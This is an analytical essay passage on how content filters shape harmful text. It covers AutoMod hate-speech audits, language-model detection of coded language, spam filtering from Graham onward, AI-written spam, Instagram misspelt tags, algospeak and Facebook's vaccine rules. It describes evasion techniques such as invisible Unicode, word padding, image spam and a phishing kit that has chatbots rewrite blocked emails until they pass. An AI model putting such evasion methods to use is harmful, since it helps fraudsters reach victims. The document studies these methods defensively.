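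| Dataset | Content | Hateful comments caught | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts designed to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| *ToxiGen* | Implicit hate generated by GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| *Latent Hatred* | Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |

The overall figure of 22% depends on how many comments came from each dataset, so it does not estimate the share of hate that gets through in real Twitch chats. The results for each dataset are more informative. On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless texts at the same rate, so its decisions did not distinguish between them.

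Unclear cases cannot explain the low figures either. The researchers counted a post from the Social Bias Inference Corpus as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, and AutoMod still missed 81% of these. From *ToxiGen*, they used only toxic statements that a different classifier had identified from the text alone with a score of 0.8 or higher, and AutoMod missed 93% of them.

Making AutoMod stricter barely helped. On the *Latent Hatred* tweets, it caught 5.3% at its most lenient active setting and 6.4% at its strictest, so no setting Twitch offers would have let a channel owner catch most of them. Perspective had a different problem with *ToxiGen*. Its scores were informative, but the threshold discarded much of that information.

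To find out what AutoMod was responding to, Shukla and colleagues had a language model look for swear words in the hateful comments that AutoMod missed. About 90% contained none. The researchers then took 110 missed comments that were offensive but contained no slurs, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod blocked all 110. The comments had expressed the same hostile ideas before the change, so adding a slur was enough to trigger a block, though AutoMod may also respond to other things. AutoMod was right to block the new versions, since slurs can break Twitch's rules by themselves.

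The researchers also tested harmless uses of 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write positive, educational or neutral sentences around the phrases, such as one saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's own rules allow even some otherwise prohibited terms when a user clearly means them in an empowering way. These sentences were built around phrases likely to trigger the filter, and AutoMod blocked only 2% to 9% of harmless comments on the three datasets other than DynaHate.

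AutoMod also ignored the rest of the conversation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones. A filter that judges each message separately cannot recognise a quotation when only the previous message shows that it is one.

The comments came from existing datasets, so filtering only sorted them, and those it missed were mostly hateful comments without swear words. This supports the disguise claim, but the missed comments were not necessarily polished. The three that Shukla and colleagues print beside versions containing slurs are crude riddles about ethnic and religious groups, which any reader would recognise as insults.

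### How far language models have closed the gap

Better technology than AutoMod was available at the time. Shukla and colleagues gave seven language models Twitch's rules on hateful conduct and asked them to judge 10,000 comments, half of them hateful. The models did better than AutoMod, even though they had no training for this task and were small by the standards of leading chatbots, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

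We would expect this from the way language models learn. They train on enormous amounts of ordinary text, which includes stereotypes, jokes and arguments about what a remark really meant. They can also apply a rule written in plain language, while an older classifier has to infer the rule from labelled examples. But a live chat filter has to handle a very large number of messages and classify each one almost instantly, which helps explain why a platform might keep using a simpler classifier.

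More recent tests use harder material, such as euphemisms, where a model has to notice that an innocent expression stands for something the writer avoids naming. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 2,000 hand-labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The posts included euphemisms and other coded language. The researchers wrote a description of how people hide meaning, added it to the models' instructions, and compared the results with those from four earlier descriptions.

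The new description raised accuracy over the best earlier one by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 must therefore have misjudged at least 3.8% of the posts with the earlier one. The small gain for Sonnet 4.6 could mean either that it had few errors left to fix or that the new description did little to fix them.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on coded language in Chinese customer reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small version of Qwen2.5 was most often right when it flagged a review. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance between finding coded reviews and avoiding false alarms. So language models face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as older classifiers, even with a definition and examples in their instructions.

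Both studies measure whether a model notices coded language. A moderator must also decide whether the hidden meaning is harmful, because customers and social media users sometimes write in code for harmless reasons. *When to Invoke* (2026) cites earlier research in which models often relied on the names of demographic groups when judging implicit hate. *ToxiGen* was meant to remove this shortcut. The cited research is too old to show how often the newest models use it.

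The *SITO* audit is closer to a direct test of moderation in 2026. The service it examined missed about one in nine harmful English cases, and it missed subtle cases more often than others. AutoMod had missed nearly four in five hateful comments. The two audits used different material, so the gap between their results is not a precise measure of progress. The results suggest that newer systems recognise much more implicit harm than AutoMod did, but still find it harder to detect than explicit harm.

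### What no classifier can recover from the text

Even a perfect classifier would make some mistakes if it saw only the text, because it would have to give identical texts the same score. Suppose a mail system receives 1,000 copies of the same short note about an overdue invoice, 980 from real suppliers and 20 from thieves. The filter can either pass them all or block them all. Since losing honest mail is a serious problem, the filter's designer will almost certainly choose to pass them.

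More generally, if a share p of identical texts is harmful, the lowest error rate any text-only classifier can achieve on them is p or 1 - p, whichever is smaller. For the invoices, the filter achieves this low rate of 2% by letting every thief's invoice through. A larger model or more training data can improve the estimate of p but cannot reduce the error below this limit. Only information from outside the text, such as whether the sender's account is genuine, can separate the two groups.

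The missing information varies by case. For the invoice, it is whether the debt exists. For a joking threat, it is the relationship between the two people, and for a reclaimed slur, it is often who is speaking. Mendelsohn and colleagues similarly argue that a dogwhistle's meaning depends on the speaker, audience and situation as well as the words.

In other cases people disagree about what counts as harmful, and more information may not settle the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of *HateCheck* because they found no agreement, either in the research or among the campaigners they interviewed, on when a joke is hateful. In *Latent Hatred*, all three annotators chose the same label for only 45.6% of the tweets, though at least two agreed on 95.3%. Some of the disagreement may have come from carelessness, but where careful people disagree about a text, a classifier's accuracy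 partly measures how well it predicts the majority's opinion.

These limits affect what would get through a much better filter. A good enough classifier should detect any insult that a typical reader can recognize from the words alone. The harmful text it missed would increasingly be text whose harm depends on information that isn't in the classifier's input.

A hateful phrase obscure enough to hide its meaning from a well-informed classifier will probably hide it from most readers too, so it reaches only people who already know the code. Disguise doesn't weaken a fraudulent invoice, because the invoice works only if the reader fails to see the intent. Better classifiers should therefore hinder people spreading hate more than thieves whose messages already look exactly like honest ones.

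## What have email filters done to spam?

Email has the longest record of writers adapting to filters. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Paul Graham predicted that good filters would weaken spam until it was no longer worth sending. This is the opposite of the worry that the most persuasive messages survive filtering. Later evidence can test his prediction.

### Graham's forecast

Graham's filter used a version of naive Bayes, the word-weighing method that Dalvi and colleagues later tested against a simulated spammer. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each collection. From the counts, he estimated how likely an email containing that word was to be spam. For each new email, the filter picked the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 50% and combined them:

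P = p₁p₂...p₁₅ / [p₁p₂...p₁₅ + (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)...(1 - p₁₅)]

If an email contains two words with spam probabilities of 97% and 99%, the formula gives a combined probability of 99.97%. Words that are rare in spam, such as "tonight", lower the result. The filter treated anything above 90% as spam. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, and when Graham wrote the essay it had not yet blocked any legitimate mail.

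Graham compared most earlier filters to pesticides that only create a resistant strain of insects. Programmers wrote rules against particular phrases, and spammers found ways around them. He was more hopeful about his own filter because it kept learning. If spammers misspell a word to hide it, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word was, since honest people rarely write it. To beat such a filter, spammers would have to make their emails look like the recipient's ordinary mail, and Graham doubted they could do that and still sell much.

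Graham reasoned that spammers use lurid sales pitches because some readers find them exciting, so a filter that blocks those pitches makes spam less effective. He expected future spam to be a neutral sentence followed by a link, because filters would block anything stronger. He put the response rate for spam at 15 per million at best, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spammers could profit from such a low rate only because sending email cost them almost nothing. He argued that if filters lowered the rate further, by blocking messages or by forcing spammers to tone down their pitches, fewer businesses would use spam, and spammers would eventually stop sending it.

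The pesticide comparison supports the claim that filters select for disguise, but not the claim that they select for persuasion. An insect that survives the spray doesn't necessarily eat more of the crop. Graham thought spam that could evade filters would sell less.

Graham also expected filters to hurt some spammers more than others. Some companies sent bulk mail under their own names and included the notices that state laws required, such as how to unsubscribe. Filters can easily recognise those notices, so he thought filtering would put these companies out of business. Senders who hijacked other people's mail servers would be harder to stop. This selection among senders could leave a larger share of spam coming from criminals, even as each pitch got weaker.

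### Four messages that got through

A few months later, in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham reported that his improved filter had missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in one month. Two got through because they happened to contain words common in his own mail. Another was carefully worded, came through someone else's insecure web form, and scored 88%, just under the threshold. Only one was the kind he had forecast. Its sender claimed to have finished a homepage and asked him to look at it, and the link led to an advertisement for a pornographic site.

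Four messages from one man's inbox are too few to establish a trend, but they show how mixed the text that survives a filter can be, since half of them got through by luck.

Graham argued that neutral messages with a link must get few responses, because otherwise every spammer would send them. This is the earlier objection that a filter only removes options, and it seems right for most sales pitches. But Graham had trouble with the one type of sales pitch that he said needs no sales talk, a note that seemed to come from a woman inviting the reader to chat or to look at her profile on a dating site.

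That exception has become more important than Graham probably expected. Dilution is a much bigger threat to spammers who advertise than to those who impersonate, because a pill seller who has to write like a friend must drop most of the sales pitch, while an impostor, like the thief with the fraudulent invoice, can keep the whole message.

### Which disguises lasted

Most of the disguises that spammers adopted in the next few years did not make their emails resemble ordinary mail. Fawcett traces the sequence up to about 2003. Early spam had stock subject lines about easy money or cheap mortgages, and email programs began to filter on them. Filters then started scanning the body of the message for telltale phrases. Spammers broke up the telltale words with stray punctuation or with formatting code that readers don't see. Some filters began to strip this clutter out before scanning and to count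 it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also added common English words and nonsense words, usually where readers would hardly notice them.

Calton Pu and Steve Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, tracked spammers' techniques across more than 1.4 million spam messages from 2003 to 2006. Some techniques nearly disappeared, while others persisted or even spread although filters already checked for them. Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, say spammers abandoned older tricks for new ones because filters had been retrained to catch them. Spammers seem to have cycled through tricks, each useful only until filters could detect it, rather than settling on ones that filters couldn't stop.

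Padding spam with innocent words had mixed results. In tests that Bhowmick and Hazarika review, adding random words got spam past SpamBayes, a popular free filter built on Graham's ideas, but not past CRM114, another free filter. Adding common words worked even better against SpamBayes, but CRM114 remained very resistant. Padding can also cause filters to block more honest mail, because when a user marks a padded message as spam, the filter may learn to treat its ordinary words as suspicious.

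Spammers also put their text in pictures, where a filter that reads only text can't find it. Bhowmick and Hazarika write that such image spam made up as much as 85% of all spam in the years up to 2010, but the study they cite for this dates from 2008, so the figure deserves some caution. Filter developers added software that reads the text in pictures, and spammers began to distort the text to defeat it, which also made it harder for people to read.

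So several of the best-documented ways of disguising spam made it uglier, and a misspelt or distorted advertisement seems unlikely to persuade anyone who would have ignored a clean one.

Some tricks, however, don't change what the reader sees. When a spammer breaks up a word with invisible characters, the filter processes the broken word but the reader sees a whole one. The spammer then doesn't have to dilute the pitch, contrary to Graham's forecast. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes a campaign that used this old trick on financial terms and sent up to 2.37 million emails on a weekday. That figure is for emails sent, not delivered. The trick makes a message neither more nor less persuasive. But Graham pointed out in 2003 that a filter can reassemble the disguised words and treat the disguise as evidence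 of spam.

Spammers did not write all of the spam that got past the filters. When a spammer forges a sender's address, mail servers that can't deliver the message send a bounce notice to the real owner of that address. Bhowmick and Hazarika describe a test of six free filters on 49,086 messages, in which these notices made up 1% of the spam. The filters could catch 98% of the spam but misclassified nearly all the notices. On those figures, bounce notices were roughly half of the spam that got through. They look like ordinary mail because they are ordinary mail sent to the wrong person, and nobody wrote them to persuade anyone.

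Not every change in spam is a reaction to filters. In April 2003, sellers advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards mainly by spam, and Fawcett found that the campaign's vocabulary soon lost most of its value for predicting spam. Stock-market scams came back in the first half of 2013 and on some days made up half of all spam, according to a security report that Bhowmick and Hazarika cite.

### Did spam stop paying?

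Email filters didn't stop spammers. De Wang, Danesh Irani and Calton Pu (2013) analysed about 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* and concluded that the spam business was changing rather than dying. Bhowmick and Hazarika cite a 2014 estimate of 54 billion spam emails a day.

Graham's prediction about response rates held up much better. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich, Levchenko and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that was sending spam and redirected some of the links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, or about 0.08 per million, nearly 200 times lower than Graham's 15. The comparison is rough, since Graham gave a best case and a response need not be a purchase, but differences in measurement alone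 are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Blocking alone could explain a response rate this low, so the whole fall should not be credited to weaker pitches. A filter that misses 5 messages in 1,000, as Graham's did, would reduce 15 responses per million to 0.075 even if spammers did not change their messages. In the pharmacy campaign, the receiving mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages. The study cannot show how much diluting the pitches added to the fall.

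Graham's forecast failed mainly because he underestimated how cheap sending could become. Kanich and colleagues calculated that the pharmacy campaign would have lost money at the price spammers charged to send other people's messages, so it made sense only for someone who controlled the hijacked computers. Filters had made spam unprofitable for customers who paid that price, roughly as Graham expected. But a spammer with nearly free computers could make up for a filter by sending more messages, instead of rewriting them or giving up. If a filter blocks 99% of messages and the spammer sends a hundred times as many, the same number of equally badly written messages arrive as before.

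Spam also shows signs of the sorting that Graham predicted. By 2014, spammers were increasingly distributing viruses and links to phishing sites, according to industry reports that Bhowmick and Hazarika cite. An email that steals a password usually does more damage than one that sells diet pills, so the average harm of a spam message may well have risen. Filters could have contributed by making advertising unprofitable while fraud still paid. But people also started to bank and shop online over the same period, which gave thieves more to steal, and that alone would probably have produced much the same trend.

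### Why a scammer might prefer an implausible story

Spam often seems far less convincing than it could be. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). The scammers in the title promise the reader a share of a fortune, then ask for a series of fees to release it. This scam was notorious by 2012, so a scammer who wanted to seem credible would surely have named another country.

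Herley's answer is that sending the first email takes the scammer almost no effort, but everyone who replies needs a long correspondence. Most people who reply will become suspicious before they pay, which makes them false positives for the scammer. A story that only the most gullible readers believe keeps the others from replying, so the scammer spends time mostly on people who are likely to pay.

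Suppose a scammer sends a million emails, takes $2,000 from each victim, and spends $50 worth of time on each person who replies.

| | Plausible story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 20 | 10 |
| Money taken | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of answering | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Profit | -$10,000 | $17,500 |

A sender who uses the plausible story finds twice as many victims but still loses money. Senders may therefore have good reason to choose a less persuasive text.

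Herley's argument is theoretical. He did not interview scammers, and some of them may simply write badly. But the argument can hold even if scammers don't understand it, since those who happened to send far-fetched stories would have made more money and stayed in business longer. It also applies only when scammers have to work to answer replies. A phishing page collects passwords automatically, so whoever runs it has no reason to put anyone off.

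Herley's argument is about the scammer's absurd story, though people often retell it as an explanation of spelling mistakes. A scammer could have a chatbot correct every sentence and still keep the story about a prince and a locked bank account. The polish would reduce the scammer's profit only if it led people who would never send money to reply.

Filters make this kind of screening harder because a far-fetched story uses distinctive words. Fawcett notes that "Nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam until the scam spread, and "republic" scored high in Graham's filter partly because of the scam. A scammer whose usual story is blocked might switch to a plainer one and attract many replies from people who will never pay. In the example, that turns a profit of $17,500 into a loss of $10,000, even if every plain message is delivered. The filter would then have led the scammer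 to write more persuasive text, as feared, but it would also have given the scammer good reason to give up.

But with the same figures, the plausible story earns more once a correspondence costs less than about $21, which seems easy to achieve if a chatbot writes the replies. Scammers would then have a reason to make their stories more believable whether or not anyone filtered their mail.

### Polished spam after ChatGPT

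Spam became more polished after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best measurement comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, led by Wei Hao, who worked with the email-security company Barracuda. They used software that detects AI-written text to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails from before ChatGPT's release, so the researchers used those to measure how often the software mistook human writing for AI writing.

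By April 2025, AI was writing at least about 51% of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*. The share was only about 14% for business email compromise, in which a thief typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. The AI-written emails used more formal and sophisticated language than the others and had fewer grammatical errors. Some appeared to be reworded versions of the same message. AI-written emails did not differ significantly from the others in urgency, a standard way to make people act without thinking.

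Barracuda had detected these emails, so the 51% describes the spam that a filter catches. AI's share of the spam that reaches people could be very different. Suppose the filter catches 99% of human-written spam and 95% of AI-written spam. If AI wrote 51% of the caught messages, it wrote about 84% of those that got through. If the two detection rates are swapped and AI still wrote 51% of the caught messages, it wrote only about 17% of those that got through.

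The study does show that polish often fails to get spam past a filter. According to Barracuda's summary, AI probably wrote most of the messages in the average junk folder. Filters stopped those messages despite whatever advantage good grammar gave them.

### Filters or cheap writing?

The researchers' public comments differ on why spammers use AI. In Columbia Engineering's announcement, Hao said that attackers mainly want better-written emails, with fewer typos and grammatical errors, and are not changing their strategies. He added that this makes spam harder to detect. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, he put evading spam filters first and reducing errors second. Both are reasonable guesses, but the researchers had only the emails, and they can't tell from a well-written sentence whether its author was thinking of the filter or the reader.

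Another, simpler explanation is that good writing became cheap. Before 2022, a spammer with poor English had to hire someone or send the email with its mistakes. Afterwards, a chatbot could correct it in seconds for next to nothing. Spammers would have used chatbots this way even without spam filters, as many honest people did.

The timing favours this explanation. For about twenty years, spammers had faced filters that learn from examples, yet the human-written emails in Hao's data were still less formal and had more mistakes. If good grammar had helped a lot in getting past filters, more spammers would presumably have paid for it earlier. The writing improved when the price of good writing fell, without any comparable change in filtering.

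The AI-written emails had better grammar than the human-written ones but showed the same level of urgency, and the unchanged urgency points to the same conclusion. Pressure to act at once is a familiar sign of spam, so a spammer rewriting mainly to get past a filter would have good reason to tone it down. Graham's forecast also implied that pitches would get milder.

The multiple versions are harder to explain without filters. A recipient normally sees only one version of an email, so sending other people different wording does nothing to persuade that recipient, but it helps spammers get past filters that look for identical copies. Barracuda suggests that spammers may also be comparing versions to see which gets more clicks, as advertisers do. That could produce more persuasive spam, but the comparison would depend on readers' clicks and would work just as well without a filter.

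The gap between 51% and 14% fits either explanation. Someone sending millions of emails gains a lot from a tool that produces many variations, while a thief writing to one finance director can spend an hour on the message. However, if AI appealed mainly because it made emails more convincing, one might expect thieves who depend on a single convincing email to have adopted it fastest, but they adopted it much more slowly than ordinary spammers.

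Cheap writing may matter more for personalised phishing, which used to take research as well as good prose. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had a system search the web for information about each of 7,700 participants and write an email to match. Each email cost about $0.03, and the click rate was almost three times that of generic phishing. They also cite an estimate by Barracuda that personalised messages are 0.1% of phishing emails but are linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is roughly right, cheaper personalised emails could do more harm than better grammar in spam generally, and filters would have done little to make them cheaper.

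Three cents per email is still expensive for spam. A million such emails would cost about $30,000, or $2,000 per response at Graham's best rate of 15 responses per million. A pill seller could not afford that even if the response rate tripled, but a thief who expects a company to transfer a large sum could. Cheap writing therefore helps most with the frauds that were already the most damaging.

The two causes can also act together. Filters give spammers a reason to reword their messages, and with a chatbot the rewording takes almost no effort. Researchers would need to compare filtered and unfiltered channels over the same years to separate the two causes. If scams sent by post became just as polished after 2022, filters would be very unlikely to be the cause.

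### A kit that rewrites blocked emails

At least one phishing kit rewrites emails specifically because filters block them. In *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November 2026 on a $6,000 kit that tests emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites the blocked ones until they pass. The report is based on findings from Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of the security company Varonis. Spammers may have first adopted AI for other reasons, but this kit's buyers are paying for a tool that rewrites emails to get past filters.

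Testing spam before sending it is an old idea. In 2003, Graham mentioned a company that would run a customer's mail through SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, and report whether it would get through. In December 2025, the email-security company Abnormal AI described another phishing kit, which checks a draft for features likely to trigger a filter and suggests corrections. The newer kit makes the corrections itself. Software like this could run the thousands of tests that Lowd and Meek's searches needed. How much these tests help a spammer depends on whether the same filter protects the recipient, which is why Graham wanted each user to have a different one.

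A seller's description of a kit doesn't establish how well it works. Even if the kit works as described, it rewrites messages based on the filter's verdict, which shows only whether a message passed. If the chatbot weakens the pitch to get a message through, the new version still counts as a success, although fewer readers may fall for it. An operator could also count clicks and keep the versions that do best on both measures, but then selecting for clicks, not the filter, would be making the emails more persuasive.

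The kit also removes patterns typical of machine writing, evidently because its makers think filters or readers have begun to treat them as a warning sign. If AI writes half of all spam, smooth and formal prose may become evidence that a message is spam, as borrowed words did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation. Spammers may then have to make their writing a little worse to get past filters.

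## What happens to banned speech on social platforms?

Spammers write to strangers, who will delete a message they can't read. People on social platforms often write for readers who share their interests and will learn a new spelling to keep a conversation going, so less of their meaning is lost when they disguise their words. Many of them also write out of anger or loneliness, not for money, so a block may affect them differently.

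### Instagram's restricted tags

Around April 2012, Instagram restricted some of the hashtags (searchable labels on posts) used by communities that treat anorexia or bulimia as a way of life rather than an illness. Searches for some tags stopped returning results, while searches for others still worked but showed a warning and links to sources of help. Users could still put a blocked tag on a post, so the filter, which was a short list of words, only affected searches.

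Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users got around the platform's restrictions on certain tags by misspelling them. The misspellings grew more complex over time. Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, reports that the 17 restricted tags turned into hundreds of variants, about 40 for each tag. Posts with the variants received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

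Like masking a swear word, this disguises the post without polishing it, and the picture and caption can stay the same. The finding supports the claim about disguise, but it is not evidence that the posts became more persuasive.

The extra likes and comments may also reflect how easily people found the posts rather than how the posts affected them. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that a search now turned up dozens of similar tags, which gave people more posts to look at. Posts that carried only a blocked tag had also dropped out of search results, so fewer people would have found and liked them. Part of the 15–30% gap could therefore come from the restriction working as intended on the original tags.

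### Did the restriction cause the change?

The university's headline was that banning words makes the problem worse. Another possible explanation is that casual users left, while the most committed and most unwell users stayed and developed their own spellings.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) compared the same Instagram data with posts from Twitter, which had not restricted these tags. After the restriction, the share of posts with a variant spelling rose by 13 percentage points on Instagram, while the change on Twitter was small and not statistically significant. Over the whole study, 51.9% of the Instagram posts contained a variant, compared with 15.0% of 4,043 tweets.

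The 51.9% overstates the amount of disguise. The researchers counted any close relative of a restricted tag as a variant, and the most common one-character variants included "bulimic" and the plural of "eating disorder", which are ordinary words. Spellings further from the original are better evidence of disguise. At least 10% of the Instagram posts had a tag four characters away from a restricted one, while only 23 of the tweets (0.6%) had a tag more than one character away. A general fashion for odd spelling would probably have shown up on both platforms, so the restriction very likely caused most of the larger misspellings.

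Successive waves of new members, rather than the committed users who stayed, seem to have pushed the spelling further from the original. Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers, who had been posting in the community for less than ten weeks, used the variants most, and that individual members returned to standard spelling the longer they stayed. People who posted for at least ten weeks in total were only about 4% more likely to use a variant than people who left sooner.

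The researchers offer three explanations for this. Newcomers may have used extreme spellings to show that they belonged or to claim a tag as their own, and neither motive has much to do with evasion. Or some newcomers may have been old members whose accounts Instagram had banned, returning under new names and taking more care. The data can't rule out this last explanation, which would mean that committed users were behind some of the extreme spellings.

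Stewart and colleagues also compared the popularity of posts by the same person, controlling for the number of tags. Posts with more heavily altered spellings still got slightly more likes, apparently around 1% more per changed character, but did not differ significantly in comments. Much of the original 15–30% gap therefore probably came from who was posting and how many tags they used.

The greater amount of self-harm content is harder to attribute to the restriction, because the Twitter comparison covered only spelling. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a review, describes another study by Chancellor's group in which people who posted pro-eating-disorder content on Instagram showed signs of increasingly severe mental illness over time. If the posters were becoming more ill anyway, their later posts, which also had the most altered tags,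 would mention self-harm more often. People in the worst condition may also have been the most determined to find each other. Either could be true even if the restriction made no one worse.

These studies also don't estimate how many people would have come across the content if Instagram had done nothing. People who searched for an ordinary word no longer found these communities under it, which may have mattered most for those who weren't already looking for them.

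*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later went beyond misspelling and stopped using hashtags or any other text that would connect a post with the subject, so moderators had only the picture to judge. The essay describes an image that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, considers acceptable because it focuses on nutrition and fitness, and raises the question of what would happen without the words printed on it. A bare photograph of a thin person, like a plain invoice, is a good disguise because innocent people post the same thing. But strangers can't find an untagged post through a tag search, so its author loses some of the audience that the misspelt tags had kept.

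### Algospeak

Users now call this sort of wording algospeak. It includes misspellings, substitute words, emojis and even gestures meant to keep a platform's automated moderation from recognising a subject. It is most closely associated with TikTok, where many people believe that certain words will get a video removed or shown to fewer viewers.

Much algospeak is about harmless topics that TikTok permits, such as sex education, gay and transgender life, and users' own mental health. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024), Kendra Calhoun explains that users of all backgrounds censor their own language, but those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Many of Calhoun's examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. Calhoun also notes that there were no public statistics on TikTok's moderation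 practices, so it is hard to tell how many of these fears were justified. A filter can evidently change how people write even when it wouldn't have blocked their posts.

This makes growth in coded language a poor measure of growth in disguised harm. It also weakens Graham's defence of treating a misspelt word as a sign of bad intent, because people with no bad intent often use misspelt words on TikTok. Suppose 100 videos use the same coded word for suicide, and 95 of them come from people seeking or offering support. A filter that learns to block the code will block those 95 along with the 5 harmful ones. If it allows the code, the 5 harmful videos are hard to pick out from the other 95, whose makers use the code partly to avoid the filter.

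Daniel Klug, who has studied algospeak, explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon detects a simple respelling and people move to a new one. Spammers go through a similar cycle, but here the audience has to keep up as well, so a code that changes every few months excludes people who have been away.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure that loss. They took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and produced 700 disguised versions, altering about 10% to 50% of each sentence. They then asked seven language models to spot the misinformation and, separately, to restore the original words. The models generally did worse at both tasks as the disguise got heavier. The study used models in place of human readers, so it can't show how much disguise would stop people from understanding a statement. Members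 of a community that shares a code could presumably understand heavier disguise than outsiders could.

That difference between insiders and outsiders affects the kind of harm that disguised speech can do. People who already share a view can keep encouraging each other in code, but someone who wants to convince the general public that a vaccine is dangerous needs the public to understand the claim, so disguising it would hinder them much more.

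### Facebook's rules on vaccine misinformation

Facebook's campaign against vaccine misinformation targeted persuaders of this kind. In November 2020 it removed one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. In December it said it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that kept repeating them. It extended the rule to vaccines in general in February 2021.

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The researchers used data from the year before the campaign to project what would have happened without it, then compared the projection with what happened up to February 2022. The table gives the results as multiples of the projection, so 0.49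 means about half as many as expected. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Engagement is the total of likes, comments, shares and other reactions.

| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |

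Anti-vaccine posts fell by half on pages and by two-thirds in groups. Engagement in the anti-vaccine groups was higher than projected, though not significantly so when compared with pro-vaccine groups, of which there were only eight. The researchers found no fall in engagement on anti-vaccine pages either, but the interval is so wide that engagement there could have fallen by more than two-thirds or nearly doubled.

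Taken at face value, the figures mean that each remaining post received about 1.5 times the expected engagement on pages and about four times in groups. Broniatowski and colleagues built a simulation to find out why. It matched the data best when they assumed that the audience of a removed page or group moved to those that remained, instead of losing interest. If that is right, the surviving posts did better because they had less competition, and they need not have been more persuasive than the posts Facebook removed.

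### More misinformative, but not subtler

The content of posts on anti-vaccine pages changed too. The odds that a post alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 1.41 times as high as the earlier trend implied. Odds are the number of posts that make a claim divided by the number that don't, so if the trend implied a share of 10%, the actual share would be about 13.5%. Reports of hospitalisation and death, promotion of alternative medicine, and claims about toxic ingredients also made up a larger share of posts.

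The number of these posts still fell. Assuming a starting share of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 expected posts would have alleged severe reactions. With the campaign there were only 490 posts, and 13.5% of them, or about 66, made such claims. The number falls by at least 31% whatever the starting share.

But the number of posts doesn't show how many people read them. If engagement roughly tracks how many people saw a post, and was spread evenly over topics, then engagement with these claims was 0.73 × 1.35, or 0.99 times what the trend implied. The campaign would have reduced the number of posts with almost no change in the attention the claims received. The interval around 0.73 is wide, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the harm claim has to be tested by counting views rather than texts.

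These findings don't show that the posts became subtler. The topics that grew on the pages included several that Facebook's rules appeared to forbid, and the claim that a vaccine kills people is explicit. Conspiracy theories took a smaller share of page posts than before, but they were replaced mostly by alarming claims about safety rather than by more respectable arguments.

Timing may be a simpler explanation. COVID-19 vaccines became available in December 2020, just as the campaign began, so few people could have posted about reactions to them earlier. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing opponents of vaccination with supporters. On pages, safety topics grew more among opponents. In groups, they grew less among opponents, so the researchers don't attribute that increase to Facebook's policy. They suggest that page administrators concentrated on claims that Facebook wasn't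 yet moderating and nobody had yet debunked. People don't need to disguise a new claim while neither the rules nor the classifiers cover it.

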